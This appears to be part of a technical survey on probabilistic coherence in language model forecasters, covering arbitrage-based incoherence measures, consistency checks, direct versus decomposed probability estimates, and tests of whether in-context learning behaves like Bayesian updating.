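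Andrews and Sarkar's worked example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011. This is also the distance from the model's probabilities to coherent ones, reached by raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount.

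This scale also distinguishes small violations from large ones, which a simple count of fallacies does not. If a model gives "A and B" a probability one percentage point higher than A, the bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.005. If the difference is thirty points, the guaranteed profit is 0.15.

### Ten rules and a market maker

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests selected rules rather than everything that a set of answers implies. It uses small groups of related questions, such as an event and its negation, and checks one rule in each group. The bettor faces a market maker who changes the price as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln p'-\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p')-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. These amounts equal the change in the logarithmic score, so a guaranteed profit means that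 another set of probabilities would have scored better whatever happened.

For an event with stated probability $p$ and a negation with stated probability $q$, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$V(p,q)=-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{p\,(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Bigr)$$

When $q=1-p$, the bracket equals 1 and the profit is zero. For the pair (0.5, 0.6), the bettor does best by resetting the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which earns about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is 0.01 or more. They compare this threshold to giving the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

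The two measures weigh errors differently. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for the pair (0.5, 0.6) and 0.005 for (0.5, 0.51), which exceeds 100% by a tenth as much. The market maker loses 0.01 and 0.0001 on the same pairs, so small inconsistencies, which could easily be noise, hardly count. Because it uses logarithms, the market maker's measure also gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. The pair (0.89, 0.01) falls 10 points short of 100%, and (0.5, 0.6) is 10 points over. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both, but the market maker loses about 0.057 on the first and 0.010 on the second. The market maker's measure makes more sense for rare disasters, because a 1% risk and an 11% risk call for very different precautions.

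### Incoherence that goes unnoticed

A forecaster can pass many of these tests without giving useful answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes their checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Checking all ten rules shows that this strategy passes seven. It fails only the three that require one probability to equal a sum or product of others that doesn't come to 50% when every answer is 50%. For example, $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$ should equal $P(A\text{ and }B)$, but the first is 0.25 and the second is 0.5.

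Rules that cover only two events at a time also miss contradictions among three. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning the same election. Any two of those figures are compatible, and the model's answers about "one or the other" and "one given that the other loses" could fit them perfectly. A linear program that includes all three candidates finds a profit of 0.167, because the probabilities sum to 150%. Andrews claims that if a set of answers passes this exhaustive test, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

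The exhaustive test covers only the questions a researcher asks, however. If those concern only an event and its negation, a model that answers 50% to both passes this test too. Adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so profits from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. The profit also reflects only the largest change needed to any answer, so a set with one bad contradiction can get the same figure as a set with twenty. Exhaustive testing can also take a lot of computation. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion joint outcomes, and checking coherence in general is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

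Neither measure penalises unjustified certainty. Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint on small open models shows how this can mislead. Within any one question format, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001, which looks excellent, but its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on most items, whether or not that certainty was justified, and answers that extreme satisfy many rules automatically. When Dragonevskiy put the same propositions to the model in a Russian format and an English one, the two sets of answers allowed an average profit of 0.064. These were token probabilities, not stated ones, and the comparison between formats was not part of the planned analysis, so the result is better evidence that the measures can miss a problem than of how large the problem is.

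### The ten checks on models from 2024

Paleka and colleagues used two sets of questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions for each check. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and asked them each question separately.

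The table gives the results for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and the correlations across forecasters between the size of violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations tended to make worse forecasts. The correlations exclude forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures: sites / news | Correlation with Brier score: sites / news |
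|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$ | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for two wordings | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | $P(A)\le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And-or | $P(A)+P(B)=P(A\text{ or }B)+P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| And | $P(A\text{ and }B)$ within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
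| Or | $P(A\text{ or }B)$ within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
| But | $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)$ | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$ | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $P(A)$ is the average of $P(A\mid B)$ and $P(A\mid\text{not }B)$, weighted by the probabilities of $B$ and not $B$ | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

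A reasoning model that failed more than half of the negation checks was clearly not calculating the negated question's probability by subtracting the original's from 100%. Faulty questions may have caused some of the failures. Each forecasting question has detailed conditions for deciding its answer, and if the negated question's conditions aren't the exact opposite of the original's, the two probabilities needn't add up to 100%. A second model screened out faulty groups of questions, but probably not all of them.

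The correlations vary a lot from check to check. With ten checks and two sets of questions, the highest correlation is partly due to luck, though the conditional check had a relatively high correlation on both sets. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the three that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. That could be a coincidence, but it makes sense if weaker forecasters often give probabilities close to 50%, which makes them less accurate without making them fail the negation check.

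With all ten checks taken together, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from the news. Paleka and colleagues also report that the error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The pooled checks were only slightly more informative about forecasting skill than an exam that involves no forecasting.

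### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar avoided ambiguous questions by asking about numbers. They drew 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025. Each prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about the 14 combinations of these ranges that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as might happen if the questions came from different users.

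They studied GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in the most detail because it seemed particularly coherent in early trials. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. These contradictions are small, but too large to come from rounding, which can produce a profit of at most 0.00005 because the model gave four decimal places. Chance variation between runs isn't the main cause either, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

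Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, mean profits ranged from that 0.002 to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Answering 50% to all 14 questions would give a profit of 0.25, because the four ranges would add up to 200%. The worst model was therefore not much more coherent than one that ignored the questions. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models by their profits, but only 32 by their Brier scores.

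Incoherence rose when questions linked several events. When the prompt covered two stocks, adding questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the mean profit for GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the one-stock test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so this result alone doesn't show that joint questions are harder. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions, each with four single events and four joint ones. In the linked sets, joint events (all four for two stocks, two of the four for two days) added up exactly to an event that the model had also judged on its own. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out so that they didn't add up to any event in the set. Profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

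They also tested forecasts of the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years later. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so coherence is one of the few qualities that researchers can measure. The profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times as high as for next-day forecasts.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when one prompt contained all 14 questions. GPT-5's prompts in the election study contained its earlier answers to related questions, so its low error rates there may not carry over to separate conversations.

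### Why coherent models tend to forecast better

In the stock test, models with lower profits also had better Brier scores. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. This correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

An alternative explanation is that more capable models are both more accurate and more coherent, because they have more knowledge of the world and are better at arithmetic and at following rules. Paleka and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of their correlations. Memorization could have a similar effect. Some of the 15 models finished training after the period covered by the stock data, and a model that had memorized the actual returns would be both accurate and coherent. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that no model had memorized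 much, but Andrews and Sarkar can rule out most of this risk only for GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the period began.

A forecaster can be coherent on these questions and still be inaccurate. One that ignored the data, gave each of the four ranges a probability of 25%, and added these correctly for combinations of ranges would have an arbitrage profit of zero, better than any of the 15 models. Its Brier score would be 0.214 whatever the stock did, close to the worst of the 15.

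Some of the link between incoherence and Brier score is mathematically guaranteed. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one always improves its Brier score, and for Mistral Small 3.2 the improvement would have been at least 0.003. That is a small part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

A better test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, which corrected GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit chosen rules, and found no reliable gain in accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over a group of related questions. A benchmark scores only the original question, and the correction can move that answer in the wrong direction. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, but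 the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

### Whether coherence norms apply to models at all

Calling incoherence a fault assumes that a language model ought to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

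They give several reasons to think that language models, like the toaster, have no credences, or degrees of belief. Beliefs aim at truth, but developers train a base model to predict text, so its internal states may represent the world without being beliefs. The training text is also full of contradictions, which a model that has learned it well should reproduce. Finally, a model assigns its probabilities to tokens, not to the claims that credences are about.

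An example based on one of Dragonevskiy's theorems makes the effect of contradictory training text precise. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and an author's style correctly indicates their side 80% of the time. An ideal base model then gives the claim a probability of 80% after a passage in the style typical of those who assert it, and 20% after one in the style typical of those who deny it. Both figures are correct predictions of the text that follows, but as probabilities that the claim is true, they contradict each other by 60 points.

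Hofweber and colleagues accept these objections for base models, which they conclude are generally arational. They reach the opposite conclusion about models fine-tuned for truthfulness, and they count RLHF as such fine-tuning. They argue that this training gives the model's internal states a new goal, and that a model that aims at truth has reason to be coherent because incoherence makes it less accurate. They define a model's credence in a claim as the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.54, "no" has 0.06 and evasive answers have the rest, the credence is 0.9.

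Their argument about truth is plausible, though they concede that human raters can reward only what they believe is true. Their definition of credence is weaker. A model trained to be right should always bet on the more likely side, as the biased coin in the first section showed. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model is asked whether it will land heads next, the model should answer "yes" every time, which by this definition is a credence of 100%.

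Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not detect them. A stated probability is one random draw from several figures the model could have given, and the spread of repeated answers depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses.

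Testing stated probabilities doesn't require settling most of this debate. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from getting useful probabilities out of it, and the second doesn't depend on whether a credence lies behind the number. Andrews and Sarkar take this approach when they treat coherence as a property of responses. A patient who hears that an operation has a 70% chance of success, and in another session that it has a 50% chance of failure, has received at least one wrong answer, even if the model has no beliefs. On the distance reading of the arbitrage profit, at least one of the two answers must be off by at least 10 points.

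This defence applies only to answers that should be consistent with each other. Two users who supply different facts should get different probabilities. Andrews recommends testing a model within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should be consistent. The basic form of the stock test meets this condition because every question about a given stock came with the same data and instructions, so a difference in context can't justify the contradictions.

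## Direct answers against answers built from parts

Many questions about probability can be split into cases. To estimate the chance that a factory will close, someone might first judge how likely the newspaper that reported the closure is to be reliable, then how likely the closure is if the newspaper is reliable and if it isn't. A language model can answer the whole question directly or answer each part. If the model is coherent, its direct answer matches the probability calculated from the parts.

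### The law of total probability

The law of total probability connects the two routes. If exactly one of several cases $z$ holds, then

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Suppose a model gives the newspaper a 30% chance of being reliable, and gives the closure a 90% chance if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. These answers imply a probability of $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$ for the closure. If the model answers 65% when asked directly, the gap is 10 percentage points, or about 0.42 in log-odds.

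The expected-evidence check in the previous section is this law with two cases, and a model can pass it by always answering 50%. A human-like pull towards 50% would also be hard to detect this way. If every probability $P$ in the factory example became $0.8P+0.1$, as in the earlier illustration of the Bayesian Sampler, the direct answer would be 0.54 and the parts would combine to about 0.56. The pull affects both answers almost equally, so they differ by less than two points even though one of the parts is off by eight points. A test of this kind therefore needs a separate measure of accuracy.

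### Asking about the whole and the parts separately

Potash tested seven models from 2026 in this way and also measured their accuracy. The research organisation LawZero trains a model to avoid such contradictions, and Potash wanted to know whether models without that training already avoid them. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and its main comparison uses 90 items.

Each item gives the model a short set of records from which it must infer an unstated (latent) variable. In one item, about the possible closure of a textile plant, 65% of news sources are careful. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. The prompt also gives the sources' track records and what three of them now report about the plant. The model then answers five questions, each in a fresh conversation: how likely the plant is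 to close, how likely one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the closure is in each case. In the correct answers, the closure probabilities for the two cases, weighted by the probability of each case, add up to the overall probability of closure: $0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$.

Besides these news items, Potash used three other families of items. In one, the model must infer from inspection logs which of three faults a machine has. Another uses claims from HoVer, a collection of statements that can be checked only by combining several facts. Potash had language models split each claim into sub-claims and replace the real names with invented ones, so that the tested models couldn't answer from memory. The whole claim is true only if every sub-claim is.

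The fourth family is about cause and effect. In one example, a laboratory charged each of 500 batteries either slowly or quickly, and 59.8% of the slowly charged ones kept most of their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer, better production line. To calculate the percentage that would keep most of their capacity if every battery were charged slowly, the model has to weight the success rate of slow charging on each line by that line's share of all the batteries, which gives 52.6%. This calculation, called the back-door adjustment, has the same form as the law of total probability.

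The news, fault and HoVer items come in two versions. One gives every probability as a number, and the other gives only phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", so the model has to choose its own numbers. Potash generated all the items from known numbers, so he can calculate the correct answer to each. He kept only those whose correct probabilities for the whole and for the cases lie between 10% and 90%, because coherence is too easy near 0% and 100%.

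### Separating noise from contradiction

A direct answer may differ from one built from parts because the model's judgments conflict or because its answers vary each time someone asks. To separate these causes, Potash asked some items in three wordings: "What is the probability that…", "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…".

Let $r_{ik}$ be the gap on item $i$ in wording $k$, measured in log-odds as the direct answer minus the combined one. Potash treats it as a fixed gap for that item plus noise that differs between wordings. The average variance across the three wordings, $\hat\sigma^2$, estimates the size of the noise. The persistent gap is then

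$$\sqrt{\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\Bigr)}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is an item's average gap over the three wordings. The formula subtracts $\hat\sigma^2/3$ because an average of three noisy figures still contains a third of the noise variance.

Suppose a model's gaps on an item are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 across three wordings. Their average is 0.3 and their variance is 0.01, so for this item alone the formula gives a persistent gap of about 0.29. If the gaps were 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the average would be zero and the variance 0.21. The quantity under the root would be negative, so the persistent gap would count as zero. Someone who tried only the first wording would see a gap of 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and would wrongly conclude that the second was the real contradiction.

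The correction has limits. Each wording got only one set of answers, so what Potash calls rewording noise also includes the ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. The three wordings are also very similar, so a gap that persists across them might still disappear with a bigger change to the prompt, such as introducing the supposition differently.

### Results for seven models

In the table, the mean gap is the average size of the gap over the 90 items in the first wording, so it includes both noise and contradiction. The persistent gap comes from 83 comparisons on a smaller set of items.

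| Model | Mean gap, log-odds | Mean gap, percentage points | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) | Rewording noise, log-odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
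| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Both were clearly more coherent than Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The other rankings are less certain.

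Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but probably for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers should remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps mostly scatter around values other than zero, so asking again wouldn't help. DeepSeek's direct answers and its answers built from parts agreed almost exactly on most items and disagreed consistently on a few. The persistent gap squares the gaps before averaging them, so those few items push it above the mean gap.

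On the news and fault items that stated every probability, no model's gap averaged more than 0.055, though each of these groups had only five items. The gaps grew when the prompt replaced numbers with words, especially for HoVer claims, where the average ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. HoVer claims, which are made of several linked parts, seem to be hard even when no words have to be converted into numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.38 on them when the prompt gave every number, while six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on fault items described in words. HoVer claims make up 40 of the 90 items, so a different mix would have changed the averages.

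The models erred in different directions. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers for the parts implied, most of all on HoVer claims with stated probabilities. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, since a HoVer claim is a conjunction. Gemini's tended to be too low. For most models, these biases were small compared with the variation from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not make a model coherent.

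### Whether a gap signals a wrong answer

In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. However, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four.

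Part of this relationship is unavoidable. If the direct answer is 65% and the parts imply 55%, their errors must add up to at least 0.42 in log-odds, whatever the true probability is. Difficulty probably also contributes, since a hard item can make a model both inaccurate and inconsistent. In the items described in words, the error depends partly on whether the model takes "usually" to mean the same number as Potash does. The gap can still serve as a warning, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

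The gap between the direct and combined answers doesn't show which one is less accurate. When the gap was above 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all items, using the combined answer would have lowered Gemini's average error from 0.73 to 0.66, made almost no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, and made the other four models less accurate.

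Longer reasoning didn't go with better coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, but the seven models differ in many other ways, and Potash ran them at different effort settings. A fairer comparison is between the three wordings of the same item given to the same model. On average, answers to the wording that led a model to reason for longer were neither more nor less coherent. So the small differences in length that arise naturally don't have a strong effect. Potash did not test whether raising a model's effort setting or turning reasoning off would change coherence.

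### Estimates for a population and its subgroups

The law also applies to populations. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of adults support a new tax, but also that support is 35% among those under 55, who are 60% of adults, and 65% among the rest. The subgroup estimates imply total support of $0.6\times0.35+0.4\times0.65=0.47$, three percentage points below the model's direct answer.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, used binary trees to test whether models' estimates are coherent. They split a population into two groups, split each of those into two, and so on. At each level they described the groups to the model, collected an estimate for each and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole population. With a coherent model, this figure would be the same at every level. They report widespread violations of this condition in current frontier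 models across several kinds of problem.

Wolf and colleagues looked most closely at persona prompting, in which a model answers as a member of a described group would. Estimates built from small subgroups often matched data from real people better than direct estimates for the whole population. They call this pattern the macro fallacy, and it held when they changed the shape of the subgroup tree and the quantity to estimate. They conclude that models have relevant knowledge about subgroups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

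### Hierarchies of labels

A classifier can also choose a specific label directly or go through broad categories, as Laya did in the first section. Joy compared both methods for Laya and Jev, the decision model from the Linda test, on 2,500 short texts. The texts came from TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, and from CLINC150 and MASSIVE, two sets of requests to digital assistants.

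Every specific label belongs to exactly one category, so the law reduces to a single product. One TREC question is how far the service line is from the net in tennis. Jev gave "numeric" a probability of 0.71 and, assuming a numeric answer, gave "distance" 1.0. This implies 0.71 for "distance", but Jev's direct answer was 0.83.

The disagreement column in the table compares the category probabilities a system gave with the totals implied by its direct answers about specific labels. It shows the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two to match, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no overlap.

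| Texts | System | Disagreement | Accuracy: direct / through categories | ECE: direct / through categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% / 60.4% | 0.058 / 0.079 |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% / 34.4% | 0.203 / 0.169 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% / 68.1% | 0.020 / 0.048 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% / 44.4% | 0.160 / 0.080 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% / 66.9% | 0.036 / 0.061 |
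| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% / 33.0% | 0.046 / 0.124 |

Going through the categories made Jev less accurate on all three sets and Laya more accurate on all three. Calibration didn't always change in the same direction as accuracy. Laya's calibration got worse on MASSIVE, the example in the first section, but better on CLINC150. The ECE changes on TREC are too small to distinguish from chance. High accuracy didn't guarantee coherence. Jev's direct answers on CLINC150 were 91% correct, but more than a third of its probability would have to move for the two sets of answers to match.

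A developer therefore can't use the size of the disagreement to choose between the routes. It does give some information about individual answers, as in Potash's study. In five of the six rows, the two routes' probabilities differed more on texts the system got wrong when it answered directly. The exception was Jev on TREC.

### Unused knowledge and other explanations

In some of these results, a model does seem to have knowledge that its direct answer leaves out. The clearest case is another of Potash's battery items. DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly gave each production line's share of the batteries and the success rate of each kind of charging on each line. Combined, these figures imply that 60.5% of batteries would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. Asked for that probability directly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the raw success rate among slowly charged batteries, unadjusted for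 production line. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging, though in other conversations both models had given every number they needed. These were only two mistakes in 70 such comparisons.

A combined answer also has an advantage over a direct one because the researcher does the multiplying and adding. The near-zero gaps on simple items with stated numbers suggest that current models can do that arithmetic when the chain is short. On longer chains, a gap may show only that the model made an arithmetic mistake.

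A simpler possible explanation for Wolf and colleagues' result is that errors cancel when many estimates are combined. If a model's estimate for each of four equal groups has an independent error of about 8 points, their average has an error of about 4 points. The average would then be more accurate than a direct estimate with an error of 8 points, even if the model had no special information about any group. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang and colleagues (2025) found a benefit of this kind without splitting anything into parts. The median of many sampled guesses at the same quantity was more accurate than the model's single most likely answer. Researchers could check for this effect by repeating the direct question as many times as there are subgroups and averaging the answers. If the subgroups still give the better estimate, the canceling of random errors isn't the reason.

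Even then, a good total wouldn't prove that the model knows much about the subgroups. Suppose support for a policy is 40% among younger people and 60% among older people, and the two groups are equally large. A model that answers 20% and 80% exaggerates the difference but still gets the total right, at 50%. This matters especially for persona prompting. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studied five open models and found that they simulate some demographic groups poorly, and that the wording of the persona prompt can change the results considerably. Checking each subgroup estimate against data for that subgroup would show how much the model knows about it.

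Splitting a question can also change what it means. Jev correctly identified "can you help me pay my electricity bill" as a request to pay a bill, with a probability of 1. When asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility", a natural reading for an electricity bill. But CLINC150 puts bill payment under "banking", which Jev gave a probability of 0. The answer built from parts therefore gave the correct label a probability of 0 too. This conflict between the two answers comes from the dataset's categories as much as from Jev's judgment.

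Laya's improvement may come from the shorter lists of options. On the tennis question, it gave "distance" a probability of 0.0001 when choosing among all 50 labels and 0.95 when going through the categories, so it could recognise the right answer. But reordering the full list changed Laya's choice in more than 60% of the comparisons on each set of texts. Laya also adjusts its probabilities according to the number of options. Joy changed the instructions, the number of options and their order all at once, so the study can't show which of these caused the improvement.

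If unused knowledge were the main cause of these gaps, combining the parts should usually give better answers. It did for Laya and in Wolf and colleagues' persona experiments, but it made Jev and four of Potash's seven models less accurate. The tasks may explain some of the difference. A question about a population draws on what a model learned in training, and naming a subgroup may help the model recall more of it. Potash's items put all the evidence in the prompt, so splitting the question doesn't help the model recall anything relevant, and each extra answer is another chance for error.

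## Updating on evidence given in the prompt

A language model can learn from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model usually continues with the French for the fourth. A popular hypothesis is that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a forecaster starts with a prior and revises it by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. If so, a model's probabilities should be coherent over time, as evidence arrives, as well as across questions.

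### The Bayesian account of in-context learning

Xie and colleagues proposed this account in 2021. A training document usually keeps to one topic, style and format, so a model predicts the rest of it better if it can infer these from the beginning. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, summarise the idea this way: in-context learning emerges because training teaches a model to capture what makes a long text hang together. The same ability would let it infer a task from a few examples. Later work, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), treats the output as an inference over hidden "concepts". With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $c$ for a concept,

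$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

This is the law of total probability again. The examples in the prompt change $p(c\mid x)$, the weight on each concept.

The concept can be as simple as a coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next flip lands heads. After two heads in three flips, this probability is $3/5=0.6$.

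The order of the flips makes no difference to this forecaster. The sequence heads, heads, tails has a probability of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, and so does any other order of two heads and one tail. Data are exchangeable when every reordering is equally probable. De Finetti proved that a forecaster who treats an endless series of flips as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis without knowing a model's prior.

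### The martingale property

Exchangeability implies a weaker condition that is easier to test, the martingale property: the expected future prediction must equal the present one. With $p_n$ for the predicted probability of heads after the flips $z_1,\dots,z_n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{n+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_n\,]=p_n$$

After two heads in three flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.6. Another head would raise it to $4/6$, and a tail would lower it to $3/6$. The weighted average of these two possible predictions is $0.6\times\tfrac46+0.4\times\tfrac36=0.6$, the same as the current prediction. If the average were higher, the forecaster would expect to become more confident of heads before seeing the next flip, and so should have been more confident already.

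The average uses the forecaster's own probabilities, not the coin's true bias, so a forecaster with a badly wrong prior can still satisfy the condition.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial to show why this matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The generated patients contain no new information about the drug. If generating them changes the model's average prediction, the model has in effect invented evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

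### Testing the models of 2020 to 2023

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, had it continue the series many times, and calculated two statistics from the continuations.

One statistic compares the average value early in the continuations with the average later. For coin flips, the share of heads should not drift. The other measures whether the relationship between two generated values depends on how far apart they are. If a model falls into runs of heads, for example, neighbouring flips will both be heads more often than distant ones, which violates the martingale property. Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Bayesian forecaster and counted a violation when a model's statistic fell outside the range this forecaster produced.

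| Data | Observed / generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 / 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 on two of the coins |
| The same coins | 50 / 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 | 100 / 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 / 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

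The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues note, even rare errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers therefore gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers.

They also measured how uncertainty changed with more evidence. They calculated the share of heads in each continuation, then took the range covered by the middle half of these shares. For a Bayesian, this range should roughly halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

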